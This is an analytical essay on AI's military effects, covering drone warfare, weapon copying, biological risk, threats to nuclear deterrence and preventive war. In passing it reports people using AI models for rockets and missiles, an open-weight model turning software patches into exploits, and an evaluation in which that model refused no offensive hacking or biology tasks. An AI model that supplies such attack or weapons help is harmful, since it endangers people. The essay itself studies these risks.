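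This is close to the worst case for the follower, because a government could reserve several data centres for weapons work and make commercial customers wait. Many projects also need little computing. The people who used Claude on rockets and drone swarms, for example, needed far less than a national data centre. China's shortage would matter most for problems that require huge searches, such as screening millions of possible materials.

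### Copying the design

Once a weapon exists, other countries can learn from it without repeating all the research. They can steal the plans, buy the weapon or capture one. In 1944, three American B-29 bombers that were damaged or low on fuel landed in the Soviet Far East. Soviet engineers took one apart, and their copy, the Tu-4, flew in 1947. Even a rival that has only seen a weapon work knows that it can be built.

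AI can speed up this kind of copying, and in software it already does. When Firefox's developers fix a security flaw in the browser, the code change can become public before users receive the update. Epoch AI found that GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, could turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. The model was some months behind the frontier, but it succeeded because the fixes showed where to look.

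Copying hardware is harder, and may be harder now than it used to be. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that modern weapons are so complex that a copier needs much of the inventor's industrial experience. Germany could follow Dreadnought quickly because it already had excellent steelworks, gunmakers and shipyards. China's J-20 stealth fighter first flew in 2011, after years of Chinese espionage against American aircraft programmes, yet it relied on Russian engines for most of its first decade. The general shape of a jet engine is well known, but turbine blades that survive extreme heat for thousands of hours are hard to make because they depend on many details of the manufacturing process.

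AI could weaken this argument if it helped engineers find those details faster. But they would still need furnaces and test stands, and would still go through many failed blades, so the bottlenecks that slow the inventor would also slow the copier. A new radar-absorbing coating might be especially hard to copy, because a photograph of the aircraft would show almost nothing about how its maker had mixed and applied the coating.

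AI might also make copying less necessary. Two countries that give similar models the same published science could arrive at similar designs on their own, as the American and British navies did with the all-big-gun battleship. Secrecy would then protect a lead less than it did in the past, especially if the models had been trained on each other's outputs.

### Building in large numbers

The spread of the Shahed-136, an Iranian attack drone, shows how a large country that adopts a weapon can gain more from it than the country that designed it. The drone costs around $35,000, flies well over a thousand kilometres and explodes on its target. Russia began firing Shaheds at Ukraine in autumn 2022, then built a factory to make its own, and within about three years it was making more of them than Iran. It launched about 130 a week in March 2024 and more than a thousand a week at times in 2025. In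 December 2025 the American military announced that it had sent a squadron of drones modelled on the Shahed to the Middle East.

A rival that produces weapons faster can soon overcome a lead in design. Suppose the leader starts building a new drone sixteen months before its rival but makes only 1,000 a year, while the rival makes 3,000. When the rival starts, the leader has about 1,330 drones. Eight months later both have 2,000, and from then on the rival has more.

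If AI made good weapon designs plentiful, factories would become the scarcer resource, and China might field more of the new weapons than the United States even with a slightly worse model. The United States has far more computing power, but China has the larger manufacturing sector. China builds more than half of the world's merchant ships by tonnage and makes about 90 per cent of the strong magnets used in electric motors, including those of drones.

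That advantage would be smaller for weapons that depend on a few components that are hard to make. China has struggled to make good jet engines despite its huge manufacturing sector. A weapon that required the most advanced computer chips would favour the United States and its allies.

### The case that AI helps small states and armed groups

*AI and Cheap Weapons* divides weapons by what makes them expensive. Some are limited mainly by expertise, which AI can supply ever more cheaply. Others, including nuclear weapons, are limited by materials and industry. Even free expert advice would not supply the nuclear material. The essay argues that as the price of capable AI falls, weapons limited by expertise will spread unless governments intervene.

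Two recent wars suggest what widely available precision weapons can do. Ukraine had almost no navy left after the 2022 invasion, but by early 2024, by its own count, it had sunk or disabled about a third of Russia's Black Sea Fleet with missiles and sea drones. In the 2026 war with the United States and Israel, Iran fired thousands of attack drones. Zakaria's *Iran and the new arithmetic of war* reports that drones made up about 71 per cent of recorded strikes on Gulf states in the first week. The United Arab Emirates alone detected 1,422 drones and 246 missiles in eight days.

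Defenders shot down most of Iran's drones, but this was expensive. Analysts measure the imbalance with the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to counter each dollar the other spends on a weapon. At $35,000 each, 1,422 drones would cost about $50 million. Shooting each one down with a single Patriot interceptor, at roughly $4 million, would cost about $5.7 billion, a ratio of more than 100 to 1. The Emirates' actual defense was less wasteful, but the calculation shows why armies are looking for cheaper interceptors. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Era of Drone Warfare Takes Root in Iran* reports that the drones that got through destroyed American radars and that one attack killed six American service members.

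Armed groups have some of these weapons too. *One‑way attack drones* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2026) describes how groups aligned with Iran use small drones, flown through a video link, against American forces. It argues that commercial manufacturing has "democratized" accurate strikes. AI could take this further by doing the work of the engineers that such groups lack. The missile builders in Yemen tried to use Claude this way.

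Scharre concludes that drones and AI are levelling the field between Washington and its adversaries. According to a summary from the Center for a New American Security, the think tank he directs (*Paul Scharre*, 2026), Iran appears to have come out of the war with the advantage despite years of sanctions and sabotage.

### The case that large states keep their advantage

The same war showed how much damage expensive weapons still do. *The Iran War's Hard Lessons* (Boot, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck 13,000 targets in Iran in the first month, with little risk to American troops. The United States fired more than 850 Tomahawk cruise missiles. The strikes killed many Iranian leaders, including Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader. Iran could hurt its enemies, but it could not do comparable damage to them.

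Whether Iran came out ahead depends on what counts as winning. *Technology, War, and the Limits of Innovation Power in the Middle East* (Danon, 2026) argues that Israel and Iran both used innovation to win on the battlefield but that neither has won the war. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) accepts that Iran's cheap strikes raised the cost of fighting but points out that the strategy is hardly new. Weaker sides have often tried to make a war too expensive for a stronger enemy to continue.

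Iran and Ukraine have advantages that a typical small state lacks. Iran has about 90 million people and has spent decades building a missile industry. Ukraine inherited a large arms industry from the Soviet Union and has received enormous foreign aid. Many armed groups with good missiles and drones got them, or the parts for them, from a state. A poor country with a capable AI model but no foreign sponsor would still have to find explosives, motors and people able to assemble them safely.

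Cheap weapons also help strong states. *AI and Cheap Weapons* cites a week in which Russia, by far the larger country, knocked out a third of Ukraine's electrical grid with drones, even though only a fifth of them got through. Cheap interceptors can also make defense cheaper than attack. The interceptor drone used by Merops, an American system that NATO forces have tested in Poland, reportedly costs about $15,000, less than half the price of a Shahed attack drone. Large states can afford more interceptors as well as more attack drones.

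AI did not design the weapons these wars are known for, so the wars are evidence about cheap precision weapons in general. They suggest that such weapons help a weaker state avoid defeat more than they help it win. This still shifts the military balance, because a great power that expects heavy losses may decide not to attack a small neighbour. The likely gain for armed groups is narrower. They could do more damage to a base, a ship or an oil plant, but would find it much harder to take and hold territory against a capable army.

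### Chemical and biological weapons

Chemical and biological weapons are the most worrying candidates for cheap mass destruction because they depend more on expertise than on heavy industry. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and years to prepare, yet its biological attacks failed, and its 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo underground killed far fewer people than it might have. *AI and Cheap Weapons* attributes these results to a lack of technical knowledge and argues that a capable AI could supply it. But much laboratory skill comes only with practice, which written advice may not replace.

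In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory biology. They randomly divided 153 novices into two groups, gave one access to AI models from mid-2025 and the other only the internet, and asked both to attempt a core set of tasks in a real laboratory. About 5 per cent of the AI group and about 7 per cent of the internet group completed the set, which is not a significant difference. The AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks, but that could be chance. The result is good evidence that those models did not turn beginners into competent biologists, but so few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

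It also provides little evidence about experts or later models. Anthropic judged that its 2025 models were well short of being able to meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research. It says that the evidence for its current models is no longer certain and that it cannot give the same assurance, so it released Fable 5 with tighter restrictions on biology. Anthropic has not shown that its models would enable an attack. In a month of activity linked to institutions in hostile states, the company found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

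Restrictions of this kind apply only while the developer controls the model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a non-profit, evaluated the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and found it only a few months behind leading American models on biology and hacking tasks. The model refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks in the evaluation. If that pattern holds, safeguards on the best closed models would delay a determined group by months, and the remaining obstacles would be laboratory skill, materials and the risk of getting caught.

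## Could AI-designed weapons undermine nuclear deterrence?

AI-designed weapons could make nuclear forces easier to find and destroy. But to escape retaliation, an attacker would have to solve several very hard problems at once and succeed on the first attempt. The argument that AI will make this affordable depends on much larger savings than eliminating engineering costs alone would bring. Fear of such an attack could become dangerous long before the attack is feasible, because governments that doubt their nuclear forces would survive may build more weapons and prepare to fire them faster.

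### The limit that retaliation sets

James Fearon's point that even a massive lead in AI would not make it safe to invade a nuclear power also applies to threats. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment made this argument about threats on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026. As an example, Winter-Levy noted that the combined economies of the United States and South Korea are about a thousand times as large as North Korea's, but the two allies have had little success making it do anything it strongly opposes.

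Winter-Levy explains this by drawing on nuclear theorists' view of a crisis between nuclear powers as a "balance of nerves", in which the side willing to run the higher risk of nuclear war tends to prevail, even if it is much weaker. A government fighting for its survival will usually run more risk than one that only wants a concession. Nuclear weapons therefore still allow sanctions, sabotage and wars over third countries, but they limit what even a far stronger state can demand.

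AI-designed weapons would remove this limit only if they took away the rival's second-strike capability.

### What a disarming strike requires

Govind Pimpale is a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that AI could make a disarming strike a realistic possibility by the mid-2030s. An attacker would have to do six things:

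1. Prevent launch on warning, in which the victim fires its missiles as soon as its sensors detect an attack, before any warhead has landed.
2. Find and destroy the missile submarines at sea.
3. Find and destroy the mobile launchers, large trucks that carry some of Russia's and China's long-range missiles.
4. Destroy every missile silo, which usually takes an almost direct hit.
5. Intercept any missiles that survive and take off.
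6. Overcome the nuclear taboo, the deep reluctance of leaders to use nuclear weapons at all.

Pimpale believes none of these is physically impossible. He thinks that deterrence has lasted because doing them all on the necessary scale costs too much, and that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold. In his view, only the United States and China have the AI industries and budgets to try.

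The difficulty of a disarming strike depends heavily on whether the victim expects an attack. In peacetime, Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, and every nuclear power keeps some of its submarines in port. An attacker that had complete surprise would need to find only the few submarines at sea. In a crisis, the launchers would scatter and more submarines would sail. A disarming strike would therefore be easiest in peacetime, when a leader would have the most trouble justifying it.

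### Why finding most of the weapons is not enough

Suppose a rival has twelve missile submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding each one. If the searches succeed or fail independently, the attacker has about a 54 per cent chance (0.95¹²) of finding all twelve and a 46 per cent chance of missing at least one. Winter-Levy says that a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

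| Chance of finding each submarine | Chance of finding all 4 | Chance of finding all 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 28% |
| 95% | 81% | 54% |
| 99% | 96% | 89% |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

The searches might not be independent. If they all relied on one new kind of sensor, they might all succeed or many might fail together. The chance of complete success could then be close to 95 per cent, but a failure would probably leave several submarines able to retaliate instead of one.

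Dealing with submarines is also only one of the requirements. If an attacker had an independent 90 per cent chance of meeting each of the five technical requirements, it would have a 59 per cent chance of meeting them all. Good missile defence would improve these odds by making up for failures elsewhere, which is why much of the argument depends on it.

The attacker could not be sure of its own odds either. No country can rehearse destroying a rival's entire arsenal, even if its navy can practise following one submarine. Simulations would be only as reliable as the attacker's knowledge of the rival's secrets, including any decoys and backup systems. Lalwani asks listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI system has located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. The president would have to decide whether to believe this, and then whether to risk American cities on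 it.

Instead of trying to destroy every weapon, an attacker might try to cut the communications that carry the order to retaliate. AI could help most here, because much of the work is hacking. But nuclear powers have prepared for this. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may order retaliation. The commander opens it after concluding that Britain has been destroyed. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a Soviet system for passing launch authority to officers in a bunker if the leadership is dead. Winter-Levy thinks cyberattacks might delay a response, giving the attacker more time to destroy weapons, but warns that a victim who noticed the cyberattack could take it for the start of a nuclear war.

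### Could AI find the submarines?

Submarines are hard to find because seawater blocks radar and most light. Navies mainly listen for them, but modern submarines are quiet, and the sea is noisy and getting noisier as shipping grows. Nuclear submarines sometimes collide because neither crew has detected the other.

Submarines have not always been so safe. In the Cold War, Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones, and many had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where the US Navy had placed microphones on the seabed. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* quotes a mid-1980s commander of the US Pacific Fleet, who recalled that his staff could "do a body count and know exactly where they were". The United States has probably lost that ability. In 2018 a retired naval intelligence officer said that in a crisis it could not count on finding even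 China's missile submarines, which are noisier than Russia's.

AI might restore the ability to detect submarines by combining many weak signals. A faint sound, a slight magnetic disturbance and an odd wave pattern might each mean nothing alone, but all three in the same place could reveal a submarine. Pruet and colleagues note that researchers have long tried to use AI to pick out magnetic traces from background noise and to merge data from different sensors. In their scenario, where undersea sensing makes a century's worth of progress between 2030 and 2040, navies would have such tools while America's new Columbia-class submarines were still entering service. The effects would extend well beyond the US Navy, because three NATO countries and Russia treat missile submarines as central to their nuclear deterrence.

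However, a century of progress at the old rate would not necessarily make the oceans transparent, because physics limits each detection method. A submarine's magnetic signal, for example, weakens with the cube of distance, so making a sensor a thousand times as sensitive extends its range only tenfold. According to Pimpale, China developed a superconducting detector in 2017 that could sense a submarine from six kilometres away. One such detector would cover about 113 square kilometres. American submarines can hide in an area that, by a low estimate, is 20 million square miles (about 52 million square kilometres), and covering it would take more than 450,000 detectors.

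Satellites could search much larger areas. Radar can sometimes detect the wake that a submarine leaves on the surface, even at night and through cloud, but the wake is clearest when the submarine is shallow or moving fast. Lasers of the right colour can reach submarines down to about 200 metres, even stationary ones, but only through clear skies. Neither method works through sea ice. Underwater drones could follow a submarine once something else had found it, if their batteries lasted long enough and they could report its position without being detected.

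Pimpale accepts that none of these methods would be decisive alone, but he thinks a country with a large enough lead in AI could combine them into a useful surveillance system within two to four years. Much of the work would be in software, which AI is good at. He is least certain whether AI can help mass-produce the satellites and drones, because much manufacturing knowledge is unwritten.

Submarine crews and designers would adapt in the meantime. Submarines could go deeper, slow down, change their patrol routes or use decoys that play recordings of a submarine. Russia and China could protect their boats with ships and sensors in waters near home. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy, suggests that AI could also improve decoys by enabling fleets of underwater drones to continually adjust their noise to imitate a missile submarine. If each real submarine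 had nine convincing imitators, an attacker that detected all of them would still have to follow and destroy ten times as many targets.

Pimpale and Winter-Levy both cite a 2025 study by Tom Stefanick, who examined these moves and countermoves and concluded that missile submarines would probably remain reliable for at least the next 20 years. Pimpale replies that the two sides might not advance at the same speed. He expects a new submarine to take at least five to seven years to build even with excellent AI, while new satellites might take only a year or two. This objection is fair if hiding requires a new submarine, but navies can use decoys and new patrol routes without building one. Stefanick's forecast doesn't resolve much of the problem that Pruet and colleagues describe, because Columbia-class submarines should still be in service decades after 2045.

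### Launchers, silos and accuracy

Mobile launchers are easier to find than submarines. They are large trucks on roads, and commercial radar satellites can already photograph moving trucks through cloud. Pimpale expects the United States to launch the first satellites of a continuous tracking network in 2028, and doubts that the country needs advanced AI to build it. AI would help mainly by sorting through the images, which already arrive faster than analysts can study them.

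An attacker that finds a mobile launcher can still miss it, because the launcher can move while the attacker's missile is in flight. A truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour covers 20 kilometres in half an hour, roughly the flight time of a land-based missile between the United States and Russia or China. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that an attacker would have to track all the launchers at once, send their positions to its own forces and strike before the launchers moved. The defender can also hide its launchers cheaply. Metal netting over a road blocks radar, cloth over the netting blocks cameras, and dummy trucks give the attacker more to follow. Pimpale estimates that Russia or China could put such measures in place within months, without advanced AI.

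Missile silos cannot move, so their safety depends on their strength. *The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) argues that better accuracy has undercut this protection, just as better sensors have undercut concealment. Accuracy matters so much because, as a rough rule, the distance at which an explosion can destroy a hardened target grows only with the cube root of the explosion's power. If a warhead lands half as far from its target, it can be about one-eighth as powerful and still destroy the silo.

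Smaller warheads could also weaken the nuclear taboo. A 1986 study estimated that radioactive fallout from an attack on America's silos with half-megaton warheads would kill between 2 and 15 million people. Pimpale argues that future missiles might land within 15 metres of their targets, so very small warheads would be enough to destroy them. The whole strike might then kill tens of thousands, a death toll he considers well within the range of wars that states are willing to start.

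That estimate is optimistic. Airfields for nuclear bombers tend to be closer to cities than silos are, and the same 1986 study put the immediate deaths from attacks on these airfields at 4 to 7 million. Smaller warheads would reduce this figure too, but Pimpale does not estimate by how much. The taboo may also depend on more than the expected number of deaths. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and a leader who used hundreds in a surprise attack could not know what other states would do next.

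Lieber and Press wrote before today's AI models existed. If they are right, AI would speed up a trend that better guidance and sensors had already begun. They conclude that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal, so at least some strategists would welcome any improvements AI might bring. Their evidence is more persuasive for silos than for submarines, because even a more accurate missile cannot hit a submarine until something else has found it.

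### Would cheap interceptors make the difference?

No plausible strike would destroy all of an opponent's nuclear weapons, so an attacker would need missile defence against those that survived. The present American system has 44 interceptors, each with about a 55 per cent chance of stopping a warhead. If operators fired four at each of eleven warheads, each warhead would have about a 4 per cent chance of getting through. The chance that at least one got through would be 37 per cent, even if the interceptors failed independently, and one surviving submarine could launch many more than eleven warheads.

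More interceptors would help, but missiles have traditionally been cheaper than the means to stop them. Pimpale illustrates this with a missile that costs $1 million and an interceptor that costs $10 million. With a cost-exchange ratio of 10 to 1 against the shield, the rival can always overwhelm it. He then supposes that AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the missile's stays the same. The shield now costs ten cents for every dollar of missiles, so the rival can no longer keep up.

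But a drop from $10 million to $100,000 is hundredfold, and Pimpale forecasts a tenfold drop. That would bring the interceptor to $1 million, the same price as the missile. At that price a richer state could perhaps outspend a poorer one, but it would have no cost advantage.

| Fall in the interceptor's cost | Interceptor | Missile | Spending on defence per dollar of missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | $1 million | $10 |
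| Threefold | $3.3 million | $1 million | $3.30 |
| Tenfold (Pimpale's forecast) | $1 million | $1 million | $1 |
| Hundredfold (Pimpale's example) | $100,000 | $1 million | $0.10 |

Even a tenfold fall in costs would require cheaper production as well as free engineering. Pimpale studied the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development made up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, administration and sales 21 or 22 per cent, and producing and launching the rockets the remaining 31 to 51 per cent. If AI did everything except production and launch for free, total costs would fall between twofold and just over threefold. A tenfold saving would also require production and launch to become three to five times cheaper, and a hundredfold saving would require them to become 31 to 51 times cheaper.

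Pimpale suggests that further savings might come from production costs, which include office work, such as quality control and test engineering, and parts whose prices reflect their suppliers' research. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost more than $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand dollars. Military products carry extra costs for paperwork and for staff with security clearances. These are sensible reasons to expect costs to fall more than threefold, but most of them depend on suppliers passing on their savings and on governments accepting less testing by people. AI would do little to cut the cost of propellant, metal and assembly work.

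In the longer essay, Pimpale expects the price of an American ground-based interceptor to fall from $70 million to about $3 million, a 23-fold reduction. He thinks a company like SpaceX could already make one for a quarter of the present price without AI, so AI would account for the remaining drop from about $17.5 million to $3 million, which is roughly sixfold. Each interceptor also needs a silo, which costs about $21 million, mostly for manual work and materials, and Pimpale does not expect AI to make silos much cheaper. The combined price of an interceptor and its own silo would therefore fall from $91 million to $24 million, less than fourfold. For a larger reduction, engineers would have to put several interceptors in each silo or several smaller weapons on each interceptor, and he proposes both.

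His more ambitious plan is to put 100,000 interceptors in orbit, where they could hit missiles just after launch, before they released their warheads. He estimates that the interceptors would cost about $10 billion, at $100,000 each, and that launching them would cost another $10 billion. The launch estimate assumes that the price of reaching orbit falls from about $1,600 to $100 per kilogram, mainly through reusable rockets. At today's price, launching the interceptors would cost $160 billion. The United States could afford either sum, since it spends more than $800 billion a year on defence.

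Submarines are a problem for this plan too. Because most of the interceptors would be over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment, Pimpale assumes that 10,000 would be needed in orbit to stop one missile, and 100,000 to stop ten fired in quick succession from the same place. Even at his low prices, the interceptors for each additional missile would cost $2 billion. If the rival paid $100 million for that missile, it would have a 20-to-1 cost advantage. A submarine may carry ten to twenty missiles, so one that survived could match or exceed the whole system's capacity. Interceptors in low orbit would also need replacing every few years as they wore out or lost altitude.

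Pimpale's best reply is that the attacker does not have to win this contest against the rival's full arsenal. If the first strike left only a few dozen missiles, several layers of defence might stop them at a cost the attacker could afford. But the rival can add missiles and decoys to its submarines before the strike. The calculation also assumes that the rival's costs stay the same, which would require the attacker to keep its AI advantage for the three to five years that Pimpale allows for construction. A rival only months behind would soon be building cheaper missiles as well.

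Others expect much higher costs. Winter-Levy cites discussion of spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a shield that might stop North Korea's small arsenal but not Russia's. The systems differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but prices would have to fall extraordinarily far for a shield against a major power to cost only tens of billions. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means, such as Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia is developing and that is meant to cross an ocean on its own.

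### How much retaliation would a leader risk?

An attacker might strike even if it could not destroy every warhead. If a strike destroyed 90 per cent of China's 600 or so warheads and missile defence stopped 90 per cent of the rest, about six would still get through. According to Winter-Levy, most academic specialists would call this a failure because they think no political aim is worth the loss of several cities. He also describes a second view, long reflected in American policy, that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, so weapons that limit the damage are worth having even if they cannot prevent it entirely.

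*Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, a chapter from a 2023 symposium, describes optimists who go further than the first view and believe that even a vulnerable arsenal deters well, because a small chance of nuclear retaliation is enough to discourage an attack. If they are right, AI would have to do far more than improve an attacker's odds to undermine deterrence, since even a 95 per cent chance of complete success would leave a one-in-twenty chance of catastrophe.

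That reasoning is most convincing in peacetime, when a leader can choose not to attack. A leader who believed nuclear war was coming anyway might strike first to limit the damage, even with poor odds. AI-designed weapons could also make threats more believable without making a disarming strike possible. If both sides thought one of them would suffer much less in a nuclear war, that side might press harder in a dispute. Second-strike capability could therefore gradually lose some of its protective effect before it disappeared.

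Any such advantage might be temporary. Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on whether AI produces new military abilities faster than the threatened states adapt. He thinks most adaptations are quick enough, but he does not rule out that a very rapid jump in AI or a slow bureaucracy could leave a country's forces exposed for a time. The United States seems to have had a partial advantage of this kind against Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s, though never enough for a disarming strike.

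Advances in software may also be easier to hide than large construction projects. Rivals would see thousands of interceptors going into orbit and have years to respond, but they might not notice that an intelligence agency had started using better AI to analyse data from its existing satellites and microphones. The software would be most useful against mobile launchers, for which plenty of images already exist, and least useful where the sensors recorded no trace of the target.

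### What fear of vulnerability could do

Governments would react before they had proof that their forces were vulnerable. The Soviet Union added warheads partly in response to American plans for missile defence, though no American system could have stopped a full Soviet attack. When the United States placed a missile-defence system in South Korea to protect it from North Korea, China objected that the system might help distinguish real Chinese warheads from decoys. A large American network of submarine-hunting satellites would alarm China and Russia far more, whatever its stated purpose.

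The simplest response is a larger arsenal, because more silos, launchers and submarines give an attacker more to destroy and more chances to fail. China's stockpile had already grown from the low 200s in 2020 to about 600 warheads in 2025, according to Pentagon estimates, without any AI-designed threat. Pimpale expects a build-up to protect a lagging country for a time, but he thinks each new silo might eventually cost that country more than the leader had to spend to defeat it. This cost argument is as uncertain as the earlier one it repeats. If the savings turned out smaller than he expects, the build-up would work, but both countries would have paid for an arms race.

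The other response, for a country that expects to lose its missiles on the ground, is to launch them on warning of an attack. In 2024 Russia announced that it might use nuclear weapons after receiving reliable information about a massive air and space attack crossing its border. A Chinese military document also allows for launching before enemy warheads arrive, and Pimpale reports that fear of an American first strike allegedly helped push China toward this policy. The United States retains the option to launch on warning, but an official said in 1997 that its policy was to confirm nuclear explosions before retaliating.

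Launch on warning makes an arsenal harder to destroy but also makes an accident more likely. In 1983 Soviet satellites registered sunlight reflected from clouds as American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided the system had malfunctioned and did not report an attack. Missiles fired from submarines close to the coast could arrive within ten minutes, while leaders might need at least fifteen to understand a warning and choose a response. A government that feared such an attack might let local commanders launch without further orders, or automate part of the decision. North Korea announced in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system.

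Less drastic precautions also carry risks. Winter-Levy mentions driving launchers faster to avoid detection and having crews communicate less so that an enemy cannot intercept their messages. Either could help a nuclear force survive an attack but make accidents and misunderstandings more likely in peacetime.

The Modern War Institute essay suggests that AI-generated decoys and false data could sometimes discourage a first strike by making the nuclear balance so hard to judge that no government would trust its chances. But the same confusion could push governments to build more weapons and spy more aggressively, which might raise the risk of an accidental attack.

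Horowitz argues that a country confident in its second-strike forces has little reason to hand nuclear decisions to unreliable AI, while one that feels exposed might accept the danger in exchange for speed. He also warns that people often trust a new technology too much at first. A government might wrongly believe that its AI had found all of a rival's submarines, and the rival might believe it too. The rival might then feel that it had only minutes to decide how to respond to a reported attack, rather than time to see whether the attack was real, even if its submarines were still safe.

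## Why could a coming shift cause war before the weapons exist?

A state that expects a rival to become much stronger may attack while it still can. The rival could promise restraint, but nothing would hold it to that promise once it had the new weapons. The danger is greatest when the shift is large and sudden and the attacker would lose little by fighting. AI could increase this danger by making shifts faster and harder to see. War between nuclear powers would be so destructive that sabotage is a more likely response than open attack.

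### Why states fight at all

War destroys lives and property, so two governments that could foresee its result would both do better to agree on that result without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon examined why states fight anyway. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 1. State A has a 60 per cent chance of winning it in a war, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. On average, war would leave A with 0.5 and B with 0.3, so any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is at least as good for both as fighting.

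Fearon found two main reasons why rational governments might still fail to reach such a bargain. One is private information. Each side knows its own strength best and has reason to exaggerate it, since a state that looks stronger gets better terms. The other is a commitment problem. No court can enforce an agreement between states, so it lasts only while both prefer it to fighting. If B will be much stronger in five years, it can promise today to leave A half the territory, but by then it will have the means to demand more. A knows this, so it may prefer to fight now.

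Such a war is preventive, because A attacks to avoid being in a weaker position later. A state attacks pre-emptively when it believes its enemy is about to strike. A new weapon could prompt a preventive war years before anyone builds it, because A acts on the strength it expects B to gain.

### How fast is too fast?

Robert Powell, another political scientist, showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of bargaining failure. In a simplified example modeled on his, two states divide a prize worth 1 every year, such as the revenue from an oil field. Next year's revenue counts 0.9 times as much as this year's, the following year's 0.81 times as much, and so on. The declining state's expected yearly payoff from war, *w*, is its chance of winning the prize for good minus the cost of fighting.

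If it fights now, it gets *w* now every year. All the years together count ten times as much as this year alone (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10), so war is worth 10 × *w* now.

If it keeps the peace, the most it can get this year is the whole prize, 1. From next year the rising state will offer only enough to stop it from fighting, which is *w* later. Those years together count nine times as much as this year, so peace is worth at most 1 + 9 × *w* later. Dividing both sides by ten shows that no peaceful bargain holds if

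*w* now > 0.1 + 0.9 × *w* later

If *w* falls from 0.5 to 0.1 within a year, the right-hand side is 0.19 and the declining state fights. If *w* falls only to 0.45, the right-hand side is 0.505 and a bargain is possible, but the rising state would have to hand over 95 per cent of this year's prize.

The same total decline can therefore lead to war or peace, depending on how long it takes. The table shows a fall from 0.5 to 0.1 spread evenly over different periods.

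| Time taken to fall from 0.5 to 0.1 | *w* after one year | Most that peace can offer (0.1 + 0.9 × *w* later) | Result in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.10 | 0.19 | War |
| Two years | 0.30 | 0.37 | War |
| Four years | 0.40 | 0.46 | War |
| Eight years | 0.45 | 0.505 | Peace possible |

In the eight-year case, every later step is also small enough for the rising state to compensate its rival. A tenfold acceleration, the rate Pruet and colleagues assumed for undersea sensing, would shorten those eight years to less than ten months.

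How destructive a war would be matters as much as how fast the shift happens. If *w* is below 0.1, the coming shift gives the declining state no reason to fight, because having the whole prize for one year and nothing afterwards is worth more than war. Nuclear retaliation would push *w* far below that level. But in the example, losing everything counts as zero. A government that expected a rival to conquer or overthrow it might consider that much worse than losing an oil field, and might risk a nuclear war to avoid it.

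Physical weapons take years to build, but they can still change the balance of power suddenly. A missile shield that needed five years of launches might offer little protection until it was nearly complete. A rival watching the launches could estimate when its missiles would stop being a reliable threat, and it would have five years to adapt or attack. A breakthrough in hacking could shift the balance overnight, but a rival that didn't know about it would have no chance to start a preventive war.

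### Who would have reason to attack?

Pruet and colleagues apply similar reasoning to two nations, one ahead in AI and the other permanently behind. The leader can keep racing or accept an agreement to maintain rough parity. The follower can try to cripple the leader's AI or wait. Attacking hurts the follower more than waiting if AI's benefits arrive gradually. But if AI suddenly gives the leader a decisive advantage, the follower may expect waiting to be worse than the war it would start.

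"Spiky" AI, which improves sharply in some areas but not others, is an intermediate case. Claude Mythos Preview's jump in hacking ability came close to it. A sudden gain of this kind would alarm a rival only if it threatened something essential, such as the rival's submarines or command network.

The assumption that the follower is permanently behind is doubtful, since Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones. A follower that expects to catch up has good reason to wait. The leader's advantage will then shrink, so the leader may be tempted to use it before it disappears. This fits *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), which concludes that preventive war is unlikely in absolute terms, but more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

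Experts disagree about whether a slower race would be safer. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period before AGI in which governments misjudge each other's abilities and intentions. A faster, more transparent race might therefore be more stable. Miles Brundage in effect replies that speed is the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety and a state that thinks its deterrent is about to fail may feel compelled to strike first.

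The worked example supports Brundage, but it assumes that both sides know how fast power is shifting. Kreps worries about cases where they do not, and her argument depends more on transparency than on speed. A fast, secret race would combine the dangers that each describes, and competitors usually have reasons to keep secrets.

### Attacking on suspicion

In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro examine what happens when a state cannot be sure whether its rival is arming. They argue that if the rival's programme is easy to see, and stopping it by force would do the state less harm than living with the result, a threat of attack can prevent both the weapon and the war. If the programme is hard to see, the rival may be tempted to try it in secret. The state may then attack on suspicion, and the rival may turn out to have no programme.

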